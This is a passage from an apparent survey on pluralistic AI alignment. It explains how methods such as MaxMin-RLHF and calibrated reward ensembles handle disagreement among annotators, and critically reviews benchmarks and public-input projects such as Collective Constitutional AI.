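MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2024, is aimed more directly at minorities. Gölz and colleagues cite their argument that RLHF may follow a majority group and ignore the rest. The developer sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy to help whichever group is doing worst:

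maximise over π the minimum over groups g of (average reward of group g under π)

Suppose 60% of people get a reward of 1 from a blunt reply and 0 from a gentle one, and the other 40% the reverse. Maximising the average reward gives the blunt reply every time. MaxMin, which maximises the average reward of the worse-off group, gives each reply half the time, so both groups average 0.5. If a compromise reply would give everyone 0.55, MaxMin always gives that reply. The overall average is then 0.55, compared with 0.60 from always giving the blunt reply.

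MaxMin ignores the size of the groups. With a 99–1 split, it would still choose the compromise, and the average would fall from 0.99 to 0.55. Whether that is fair depends on what the 1% stand to lose, and on whether they are a real group or a few careless annotators who were sorted together.

The method also needs a way to decide which group is worst off. The developer can learn only the differences between a group's scores from comparisons, so they have to choose where each group's zero lies. In the college chatbot example, this choice can reverse the result. Mentioning the Pell Grant lowers the score by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by twenty units for the other 20%, the poorer students. If leaving the grant out counts as zero for both groups, mentioning it puts the majority at −1, so MaxMin never mentions it. If each group's favourite reply counts as zero instead, leaving the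 grant out puts the poorer students at −20, and MaxMin mentions it about 95% of the time.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods using group rewards assume each group has a stable preference across contexts, even though people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Very small groups would fit people better, but each would have too little data.

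### Rewards that vote like the population

An alternative is to train several reward functions and give each a weight, without using groups or annotator identities. This ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every prompt and every pair of replies, the total weight of the functions that score one reply higher equals the share of people who prefer that reply.

Suppose an ensemble represents the cycle with three members. The first ranks the replies A, B, C and has a weight of 0.35, the second ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.33, and the third ranks them C, A, B and has a weight of 0.32.

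| Comparison | Weight of the members that favour the first reply | People who prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.35 + 0.32 = 0.67 | 67% |
| B against C | 0.35 + 0.33 = 0.68 | 68% |
| C against A | 0.33 + 0.32 = 0.65 | 65% |

Each member of the ensemble has a consistent ranking, but together the members reproduce the cycle exactly. An ensemble also preserves an ordinary 60–40 split by giving two members weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

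When the match isn't exact, Halpern and colleagues measure the average squared gap between the ensemble's votes and people's. They prove that the number of members needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error the developer will accept, regardless of how many people are in the population. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt, so they build an approximate one in steps:

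1. Train a reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each reply, instead of on majority labels.
2. For each pair, calculate the gap between the actual share and the ensemble's current vote.
3. Train another reward model on these gaps, add it to the ensemble and readjust all the weights.
4. Repeat until the error on other data stops falling.

They tested this on four datasets with ensembles of up to eight members, all built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also calculated the lowest error any single reward function could achieve if it picked one reply in every pair. Ensembles of two to four members had lower error than this on all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at around six members.

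An ensemble can beat this benchmark without learning anything. Two equally weighted members that disagree about everything would predict a 50–50 split for every pair, which beats the benchmark on any dataset where the average majority is smaller than 75%. The average is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so beating the benchmark on those datasets is weak evidence of learning. It is 76% in PersonalLLM, where models, not human annotators, supplied the scores, and 84% in a set of human judgments of Reddit summaries. The Reddit result is the most convincing, although the ensemble's members also ranked replies most similarly on that dataset.

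### Whose views do the members hold?

Calibration doesn't guarantee that each member of the ensemble represents a real person's view. If the ensemble for the cycle has only two members, the closest fit gives a weight of 0.57 to the ranking A, B, C and 0.43 to C, B, A, a ranking that none of the hundred people holds. Halpern and colleagues accept that anonymous comparisons can't identify people's actual preferences, and aim only for an ensemble that matches the shares.

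Inconsistent answers create a similar problem. Suppose everyone prefers reply A but picks B 13% of the time because their attention lapses. A calibrated ensemble would give 13% of its weight to members that rank B higher, even though nobody prefers it. The theory assumes that each annotator has a fixed preference between any two replies, so it doesn't cover this case. A developer could estimate how much of the split is noise by asking annotators some questions twice.

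Some reward functions in the ensemble may also reflect views that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues measure how extreme a function is by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen person, and prove that a developer can remove the most extreme functions without losing much calibration. But a consistent minority also looks extreme by this measure. If 90% of people prefer one reply in every pair and the same 10% always prefer the other, the minority's reward function disagrees with a random person 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's. Removing the minority's function adds only 0.01 to the calibration error and leaves an ensemble that always picks the majority's preferred reply. A developer would have to check which replies the removed function favours before deciding whether it reflects a dangerous view or a legitimate minority one.

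### A reward for each user

A developer can go further and learn a reward function for each user. Hardly anyone answers enough questions to train a separate model, so the methods that the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes share most of the model and learn only a few numbers for each person. These numbers are latent variables, which the system infers from a handful of the user's choices. In one version, they are weights on reward components that all users share. With honesty and kindness as the components,

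user's reward = w × honesty score + (1 − w) × kindness score

and the system only needs to estimate w.

This works if a user's answers have a lasting common cause. Suppose half of all users prefer blunt replies and half prefer gentle ones, and each chooses their preferred kind 87% of the time, about as consistently as people answered the contested kidney comparisons. Someone who chooses a blunt reply three times in a row is 99.7% likely to prefer bluntness. If people were only 60% consistent, that probability would be just 77%. A system that assumed 87% consistency for everyone would therefore be far too confident about what its least consistent users prefer.

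Personalisation can help even when people are inconsistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, networks trained on one person's answers outperformed the model trained on pooled answers, even for the least stable participants. However, the pooled model was a different kind of network, so the improvement may not be due to personalisation alone.

Over the sessions, some of those participants also seemed to change how they decided, so a system would need to keep updating its estimate of w. But if the system infers early on that someone likes blunt replies, it will mostly show them blunt replies, and they may come to like those replies because they are used to them. The system's guess would then look increasingly accurate partly because it had influenced the user. Occasionally offering the other kind of reply would help test the guess.

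A person who is permanently torn is harder to serve. An estimate of w = 0.5 could mean that she wants a balance in every reply, that she wants honesty on some days and kindness on others, or that the system has no information about her yet. These cases call for different replies, so a system should track the uncertainty in its estimate of w and sometimes ask her what she wants.

According to the survey, even accurate personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views, and some researchers want to limit how far it goes. Halpern and colleagues (2025) cite this risk as one reason to keep ensembles small. A few shared viewpoints preserve some variety without fitting the assistant to each user's opinions.

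### Three ways to answer

A system that has learned several viewpoints still needs a way to choose what to show the user. Halpern and colleagues fine-tune a separate policy for each member of the ensemble and describe three ways to use these policies.

**The system can show several views** by getting a reply from every policy and presenting the replies side by side. In the cycle example, the user would see A, B and C. This suits advice and policy questions because the reader can weigh the options. Halpern and colleagues also suggest merging the replies into one consensus statement, but whoever merges them has to decide what to leave out.

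In Chua and colleagues' study of Malaysian users, each prompt had three replies, in positions A, B and C. The reply in position C won on only 14 of 107 prompts, but a majority of participants accepted it on 73, which is some reason to show users more than the winning reply. The tie-breaking method probably exaggerates this contrast, since replies in position B had more total approvals than those in position A but far fewer wins. Participants also judged each reply separately, so the study doesn't show that they would want to read three.

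A developer can't get several views by sampling repeatedly from a Nash-trained policy. If people split 60–40 between two replies, that policy always gives the majority's reply, so three samples would be identical. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that offering users several samples from such a policy doesn't meet the paper's standard for serving everyone. It shows that the standard is met by the symmetric equilibrium of a different game, in which each player contributes one response and there is one more player than the number of samples the user sees.

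**The user can choose.** The system matches the user's stated preference to one of the policies and replies using that policy. A user's request is better evidence of what they want than an inference from their past choices, and someone who changes their mind can choose again. A simpler option is to instruct a single model to adopt a perspective, but Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that this often produces inconsistent or stereotyped replies. Letting users choose, like any tailoring to the user, doesn't settle what to do about requests that could harm other people.

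**Sampling in proportion to the population** means picking a policy at random according to its weight, so over many conversations a 60–40 split in the population produces a 60–40 split in replies. Halpern and colleagues recommend this mainly for creative work, where it also keeps a model from repeating a few high-scoring answers. For advice, it has the same drawback as a maximal lottery, since two similar users may get different answers. It also sometimes gives the minority's reply where a maximal lottery never would.

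Sampling is only as representative as the ensemble, and an ensemble that is calibrated on pairs can still be wrong about how many people rank a reply first. Suppose half of a population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would in a second population where half rank them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B. Yet nobody in the first population ranks B first, while half the people in the second do. An ensemble trained on pairs can't distinguish these populations, so sampling from it might never produce B for the second population, or might produce it half the time for the first. To avoid this, the developer would have to ask annotators to choose the best of three or more replies.

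For highly contested or sensitive questions, Halpern and colleagues think that all of these approaches may be inappropriate and that a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer. They add that a neutral answer can have a hidden slant. Even a careful summary of both sides on whether abortion is wrong reflects someone's judgment about which arguments to include.

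## Do trained models reproduce human disagreement?

Developers can choose a training method in order to keep disagreement and still end up with a model that loses it, so they have to test the model itself. Suppose 60% of people want an assistant to help with a certain request and 40% want it to refuse. A model could have any of three abilities:

- describing the disagreement, by explaining what each side wants and why
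- predicting the proportions, by estimating that about 60% of people would help
- acting under the disagreement, for example by telling users that the question is contested or by varying its answers

Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. A model could estimate the 60–40 split exactly when asked and still help every time. The most detailed tests measure prediction, and there is much less evidence about the other two.

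### Scoring a match

| Question | Typical score | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model match the population's proportions? | Distance between the two distributions of answers | Errors about every subgroup |
| Does it know which questions divide people? | Correlation between predicted and actual variation | Wrong proportions, or even the wrong majority |
| Does a reply cover the main views? | Share of opinion groups that the reply represents | How many people hold each view |
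| Can it predict a particular person? | Error rate on that person's answers | Failure with people it has no data about |

The simplest distance is the total variation distance, which for a question with two answers is the gap between the predicted and actual percentages for either answer. If people split 60–40 and the model predicts 80–20, the distance is 20 points. For rating scales, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. Predicting a 5 when someone gave a 4 adds less to this distance than predicting a 1.

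Xu, Santosh and Plank suggest pairing a distance of this kind with "minority regret", which is how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a model trained for that group. Regret can be large even when the distance is small, if the minority cares a lot about the answers the model gets wrong.

These scores all differ from calibration in the usual sense, which measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item that splits annotators 60–40. If the majority label counts as correct, a model that gives this label with 100% confidence looks perfectly calibrated, even though its prediction leaves out the 40% of annotators who disagreed.

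### Right overall, wrong about every group

Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and other indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. A model that predicted the national split for everyone would match the national result exactly but underestimate Malay support for the privileges by 24 points and East Malaysian support for equal treatment by 17.

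A model can even get the groups backwards. Imagine a population made up of two equally large groups:

| | Group 1 answering yes | Group 2 answering yes | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model that ignores groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model that reverses groups | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Both models match the population perfectly, so a test that used only the last column couldn't tell them apart. Developers can catch these errors by scoring each group separately, but people within a group also disagree with each other. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a warning that demographics don't fully explain the differences between individual annotators.

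### Predicting how people split

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of people's answers to multiple-choice questions, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys. It tests how well 45 language models predict the distribution of answers in each population. A model scores 100 if its predictions match the actual distributions and 0 if they are no better than giving every option the same probability. On a dataset where every question split people 80–20, a model that always predicted 62–38 would score 40.

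The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did about this well, scoring 40.8. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed at about 34.5 each. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, meaning their predictions were less accurate than assuming an equal split between answers. Models did worst at predicting the answers of religious and ideological groups.

Larger models generally scored higher. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agreed, but worsened them on questions that divided people. According to Hu and colleagues, this is because the training helps a model do the task but also narrows the range of answers it predicts, which resembles preference collapse. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers asked instruction-trained models to state percentages, but calculated the predictions of models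 without this training from the probabilities of the answer letters.

The leading models in this test date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models can do. SimBench scores correlated strongly (0.94) with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that later models would do better. However, *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which the variation in models' labels still only partly matched human disagreement, with differences between models.

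### Does reasoning help?

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and are trained partly on questions whose answers can be checked automatically. Ni and colleagues tested whether this helps models predict disagreement about hate speech, emotions in online comments and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which have this training, with ordinary models built from the same base models, with sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

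For each of their five datasets, they selected 200 contested items on which the minority made up between a third and a half of annotators. They then asked the models what share of annotators would apply a label, such as "hateful". Averaging their results over the datasets and model sizes gives these errors, in percentage points:

| Model | Without examples | With five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
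| Ordinary model, answering immediately | 26 | 24 |
| Ordinary model, asked to reason first | 21 | 24 |
| Reasoning-trained model | 25 | 26 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that training models on checkable answers makes them worse at predicting disagreement, while asking an ordinary model to reason first makes it better. The evidence that reasoning first helps is stronger when the prompt contains no examples. Whether the training appears harmful depends on the comparison, because without examples the models trained this way did slightly better on average than ordinary models that answered immediately. Forcing the trained models to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference.

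All of these errors are large. Someone who answered "50%" every time would have missed by at most 17 points on these items, since the minority's share was never below a third. That strategy would fail on ordinary items, where most people agree, but the comparison suggests that the models often failed to detect a close split. The researchers read 40 cases where the predictions of a reasoning-trained model and an ordinary one differed, and found that the reasoning-trained model usually assumed everyone would apply the annotation guidelines the same way.

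The models could barely predict which items would divide people when the items were chatbot replies, the kind that matter most for preference training. On a random sample of these items, the highest correlation between predicted and actual variation in any setting was 0.23. On most of the other datasets, much smaller models the researchers had trained on thousands of human annotations did better than the large ones. A developer who replaced annotators with a language model would therefore risk losing information about human disagreement before training began.

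### Predicting a particular person

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third Learning with Disagreements shared task, a contest in which research teams work on the same data. Fifteen teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. One task was to predict the distribution of annotators' answers to each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer.

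The overall winner on both tasks gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second with a similar approach that used ten earlier answers per annotator. The top three teams all predicted individual annotators' answers first and then combined them into a distribution. Ignatev, Li and colleagues also think that predicting the distribution directly is promising.

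On the irony dataset, the winning system's estimate of the share of each item's annotators who saw irony was off by about 21 points on average, compared with about 26 for giving every item the most common distribution. The dataset had 506 annotators but only about five for a typical item, which limits how accurate any system could be. If 30% of a large population would call a reply ironic, the share among five randomly chosen people would differ from 30% by 17 points on average. Much of the winner's error could therefore be due to chance in who annotated each item.

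Predicting individuals' answers was harder. On irony, the winning system got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent answer, and no other team did significantly better than this simple rule. On the sarcasm dataset, where annotators used a six-point scale, the winner's average error was 16% of the scale's range, compared with 24% for the simple rule.

The best results came from the two datasets in which the same four people annotated everything. On sentence pairs, for instance, the leading system had an error rate of 12%, compared with 35% for the simple rule. However, the leading systems used explanations that annotators had written for their labels. An explanation can reveal the label, so these results are weaker evidence that a system can predict someone's judgment from the item alone.

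An annotator's earlier answers were generally more useful than their demographic traits for predicting their other answers. The winning team found that examples of earlier answers greatly improved its predictions, while demographics made almost no difference, though another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model. As Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge, every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest didn't measure how well the systems would predict a new annotator's answers.

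When researchers don't have a person's past answers, some instruct a model to imitate a certain kind of person. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes these simulations as methodologically limited. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports that even when models were shown a few of a person's earlier choices between patients, they did not recover that person's preferences.

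### Describing several views

A model can answer an open question by setting out several opinions in one reply. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. Distributional pluralism instead requires the model to give each answer as often as the population does.

OvertonScore measures Overton pluralism as the proportion of reasonable perspectives that a reply includes. Its creators tested it with 1,208 participants, according to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026). The accompanying benchmark has 60 questions, and researchers group participants who have similar opinions on each one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the benchmark to test models trained to cover more views. A second language model estimates, from 1 to 5, how well a reply represents each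 participant, and the researchers average these ratings within each opinion group. This makes testing cheap, but the result depends on how accurate the second model's estimates are.

Other benchmarks take their views from existing text. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), one called PluralEval extracts opinions from online discussions and checks which ones a model's replies express. Another study compares model output with equally large samples of human book reviews. Researchers don't have to write the list of perspectives themselves, but people who post online may not represent everyone else.

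Covering more views doesn't always make a reply better. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* objects that OvertonScore always rises when a reply adds a perspective, even though the addition may lower another group's approval and makes the reply longer and harder to read. Coverage can also conflict with looking neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a moderate negative correlation between OvertonScore and political neutrality, so a bland, centrist reply may leave out views that people hold.

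A model can also describe opposing views in separate conversations. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) asked models to explain why they believed one side of a public controversy and, in a separate prompt, why they believed the other. A model scores 100 if its two replies always agree and 0 if they always contradict. GPT-5's chat model scored 19 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 66. A low score suggests that a model argues for whichever side the user requests, which takes some ability to describe both.

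Gupta and colleagues treat consistency as a sign of alignment, but it can conflict with distributional pluralism. If people split 60–40 on a question and a model took each side in those proportions, two of its replies would contradict each other 48% of the time, and it would score about 52. A model would score 100 if it always took the majority's side or gave the same balanced account both times. The benchmark measures whether a model has a stable position, so a high score isn't evidence that the model represents people who disagree.

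### Choosing when people are divided

*Who Gets the Kidney?* comes closest to testing how models act. The researchers gave language models 14 choices, each between two kidney patients, repeated the set 60 times for each model, and compared the results with people's choices. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. People chose the less popular patient in each pair 17% of the time. Across repeated runs, models made their own less common choice between 0.2% and 6% of the time, depending on the model.

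One could object that a single model isn't a population, so its answers needn't vary as much as those of many people. The researchers reply that if one system advises everyone, its answers are the only ones people get. This is a fair reason to measure the spread, but it doesn't mean that a good adviser should vary its advice at random.

When the models could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient, they very rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less often than people. Rewording the coin-flip option, for example as "I need more information", affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

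The models also sometimes decisively favoured the less popular choice. On pairs where people nearly all agreed, the models made the same choice. But on several of the contested pairs from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, most models preferred the patient that only a minority of people had chosen. Some models followed one feature regardless of the others. For example, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient in one set of comparisons, while people sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and was in worse health.

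### What fine-tuning changes

The same researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on 1,320 further decisions by the same people. Training raised the share of choices that the best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted correctly from 58% to 77%. When people could also choose to flip a coin, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about equally well.

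After training, the models flipped coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of people's flips. The researchers conclude that the models hadn't learned when indecision is appropriate. The figures don't establish this, because the models received a description of the patients but not of the person deciding. If 30% of people flipped a coin on each pair, a model that flipped at the same rate would still be wrong about 70% of its flips and miss 70% of theirs. Comparing the models' share of coin flips with people's share on each pair would be a better test.

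Accuracy is also a poor target for a model that is supposed to reproduce disagreement. On a question that splits people 80–20, a model that always gives the majority's answer matches a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, while one that gives each answer as often as people do matches only 68% of the time. A developer who selected for accuracy would therefore choose the model that never gives the minority's answer.

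*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the handling of disagreement affects a trained model. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts, with about three people rating each reply. They used direct preference optimisation to train seven models, of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. They used GPT-4o mini to score how toxic the trained models' replies were.

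| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

The paper presents this as a benefit of preserving disagreement, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting. But averaging the ratings did about as well, even though an average merges disagreement into a single number, so the benefit may have come from keeping the finer detail of the five-point scale. Reducing that scale to a binary one also weakened the effect, from −0.242 to −0.198. A simpler explanation for the last row of the table is a lack of training data, because raters disagreed at least slightly about 85% of the replies, which would leave only about 260 for training.

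Who gave the ratings mattered less. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by a further 0.035, and training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the score for emotional awareness by 0.049. Ali and colleagues found these differences across their seven models, so a group's standards can affect how a model behaves. But they generated replies without randomness and scored only toxicity and emotional awareness. A model could do well on both without ever expressing a view that a minority of raters held.

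*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that few researchers have tried to make a model's answers match a population's. It describes one method that trains a separate model for each community and combines their outputs according to each community's share of the population, such as the proportions of Democrats and Republicans. This method assumes that each model represents its community well, which is hard to check because two models can be wrong in opposite directions and their errors can cancel out, so that the combined answers still match the population.

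## What happened when developers asked the public?

A few projects have used people's answers to decide what a system does, not just to measure how well a model reflects them. In each, someone had to choose the questions, discard some answers and combine the rest. Those choices could change the outcome even if respondents' views stayed the same.

### A million voters averaged into one

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two outcomes they prefer. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million of these comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that chooses between such outcomes. They fitted a model to each person's answers, combined the individual models into one summary model, and applied a voting rule to the preferences it implied. They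 meant the system as a last resort, for when an accident is unavoidable and the law doesn't settle what the car should do.

Each person's model scores an outcome by adding up weighted features, such as the number of victims and their age, gender, health and species. It then adds random error to the score, much as the Bradley–Terry model does. The researchers combined the models by averaging people's weights, which can give a different result from taking a vote among the models.

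Suppose 60 of 100 people choose outcome A 84% of the time, while the other 40 choose outcome B 98% of the time. If each person's model counts as one vote, A wins by 60 to 40. A also receives 51% of all the answers. But if the models' scores are averaged, B wins by 0.2 points, because the first group's scores favour A by about 1 point and the second group's favour B by about 2. Averaging gives more influence to people who answer more consistently. These people may care more about the question, or they may just be applying a simpler rule, as many of the most consistent participants in the kidney study did.

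Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the outcome with the highest score in the summary model wins under nearly every familiar voting rule, including the Borda count and the Copeland rule. They present this as a solution to the problem of choosing a rule. But different rules can produce different winners in real electorates, including the hundred people whose majorities form a cycle. The rules produce the same winner here only because averaging has already replaced a million different voters with one noisy voter.

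The individual models were also trained on little data. The researchers suggest collecting a few dozen comparisons per person, but the Moral Machine supplied an average of 14. They tested the learning and averaging steps on synthetic data and then ran the system on the real data. At no step did they ask the voters whether they accepted the result.

Those voters may not have known their answers would be used as votes. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that researchers built the website to describe people's preferences, and that some of them then proposed using the answers to automate decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the change of purpose. The change matters because someone may have a preference about who should survive and still think a car should never consider a victim's gender. Visitors can't express that view if they only compare outcomes.

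In a parallel project, Freedman and colleagues gave the public a narrower role. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, Freedman's team asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of kidney patient, then used the answers only to break ties between plans that would give kidneys to the same number of people. The researchers still had to interpret the numbers, because preferring a young patient to an old one 90% of the time doesn't mean that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much.

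### Stakeholders' models vote on deliveries

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry donated food to groups that can use it. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared possible deliveries, and the researchers built a separate model of each participant's priorities. For a new donation, each model ranked the possible recipients, and a voting method called a Borda count combined the rankings into recommendations for a human dispatcher.

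In the example of the hundred people, A would again win by 60 to 40 if the models voted. Participants in WeBuildAI could also examine their own models and judge whether they were represented well, which the Moral Machine's visitors could not do. Such checks are much easier with a small group of people who know the work than with a million visitors to a website.

The researchers still made consequential choices about which features the models could use, which voting rule to apply, and how to turn participants' views about each group's importance into voting weights. Weighting votes equally would also have been a choice, because a donor and a recipient organisation have different stakes in a delivery.

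### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked people about general principles instead of particular cases. The project was a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

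Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure", and had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution for its Claude models. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

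Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, and reworded some statements so they could keep them. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way of reporting anything. This was a reasonable technical judgment, but it also kept the public from deciding a question about privacy.

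Software then divided participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The groups contain 708 and 386 people, which adds up to 1,094, more than the number of participants that the paper reports elsewhere. For each statement, the researchers calculated

group-aware consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

They kept statements that scored at least about 0.723. If support is equal in both groups, a statement needs 85% in each. These invented examples show how the rule treats different kinds of conflict:

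| Votes on a statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone agrees | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups support it | 90% | 82% | 87% | 0.74 | Yes |
| One group is divided | 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 | No |
| Nobody objects, but a fifth of each group is unsure | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | No |
| A minority spread across both groups objects | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because a statement with 83% support can fail if one group is divided. This protects minorities, but only those that the software identifies as a group. People scattered across both groups, or too few to form their own, can lose every vote. The formula also counts "unsure" the same as "disagree", so a statement can fail even if nobody opposes it.

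Statements that divided the groups did not become principles. The constitution contains no compromise on those questions and no record of the disagreement, so the model's behaviour on them depends on whatever other principles apply and on the rest of its training.

Huang and colleagues report that most statements were not very divisive. On their measure, the median statement was about as polarising as one that split people 88% to 12% with nobody unsure. They see this as evidence of common ground that could cross party lines, but accept that people may support the same principle and disagree about how to apply it.

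They also identify many of their own subjective decisions, several of which could have changed the constitution:

| Decision | What the researchers did | What a different choice could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of opinion groups | Used the two that the software found | With three equally supportive groups, a statement would have needed about 90% support in each |
| Cut-off | Kept the top statements until they had 95 ideas, to match Anthropic's constitution | A longer or shorter company constitution would have moved the cut-off |
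| Repeated ideas | Merged them by hand | Keeping the repeats would have given those ideas more influence in training |
| Importance | Gave every principle equal weight | Weighting by consensus would have favoured the most widely accepted ones |
| Wording | Rewrote "The AI should…" as "Choose the response that…" | Different wording could have led the model to apply a principle differently |
| Conflicts between principles | Left them to the model | Participants could have said which principle should prevail |

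The cut-off looks more precise than the data allow. The 275 statements received an average of at most about 139 votes each, and only about 49 of those would have come from the smaller group. With so few votes, chance alone would typically move a score near the cut-off by about 0.05 in either direction. Some statements probably entered or missed the constitution because of who happened to see them.

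### How the publicly trained model behaved

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping the rest of the training the same. About half the concepts appeared in both constitutions. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

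| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as an Elo score from human comparisons | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as an Elo score from human comparisons | 0 | 22 |

The difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant, and a 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The direction of the difference is also slightly uncertain, because the paper's table labels the row "harmfulness" while the text uses "harmlessness". On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability.

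However, the public model's answers to survey questions were 2–3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, it may have become less representative by following participants' request for impartiality.

The public model answered factual questions more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out such differences, so these examples don't show how often the two models would differ in ordinary use.

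The controlled comparison is good evidence that the constitutions caused the differences in behaviour. It is weaker evidence that public participation reduces bias, because a developer could have written the same principles about accessibility without asking anyone. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely models trained this way follow particular principles.

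Paid raters from a separate company compared the models. A more direct test would have been to show the original participants both models' replies to a contested prompt and ask which better reflected their votes.

### OpenAI compares people's rankings with its rules

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about a thousand people in 19 countries to judge individual cases rather than the Spec itself. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

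Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal reply may be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four replies and explained their choices. The researchers had generated three of the replies to express different realistic views of the best answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. A reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same replies according to the Spec.

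On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Some of the 80% agreement may come from the ranker's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the Spec. The Spec leaves room for interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the ranker applied it. The average also doesn't show whether the same people kept disagreeing, which would be a much stronger reason to offer more than one default.

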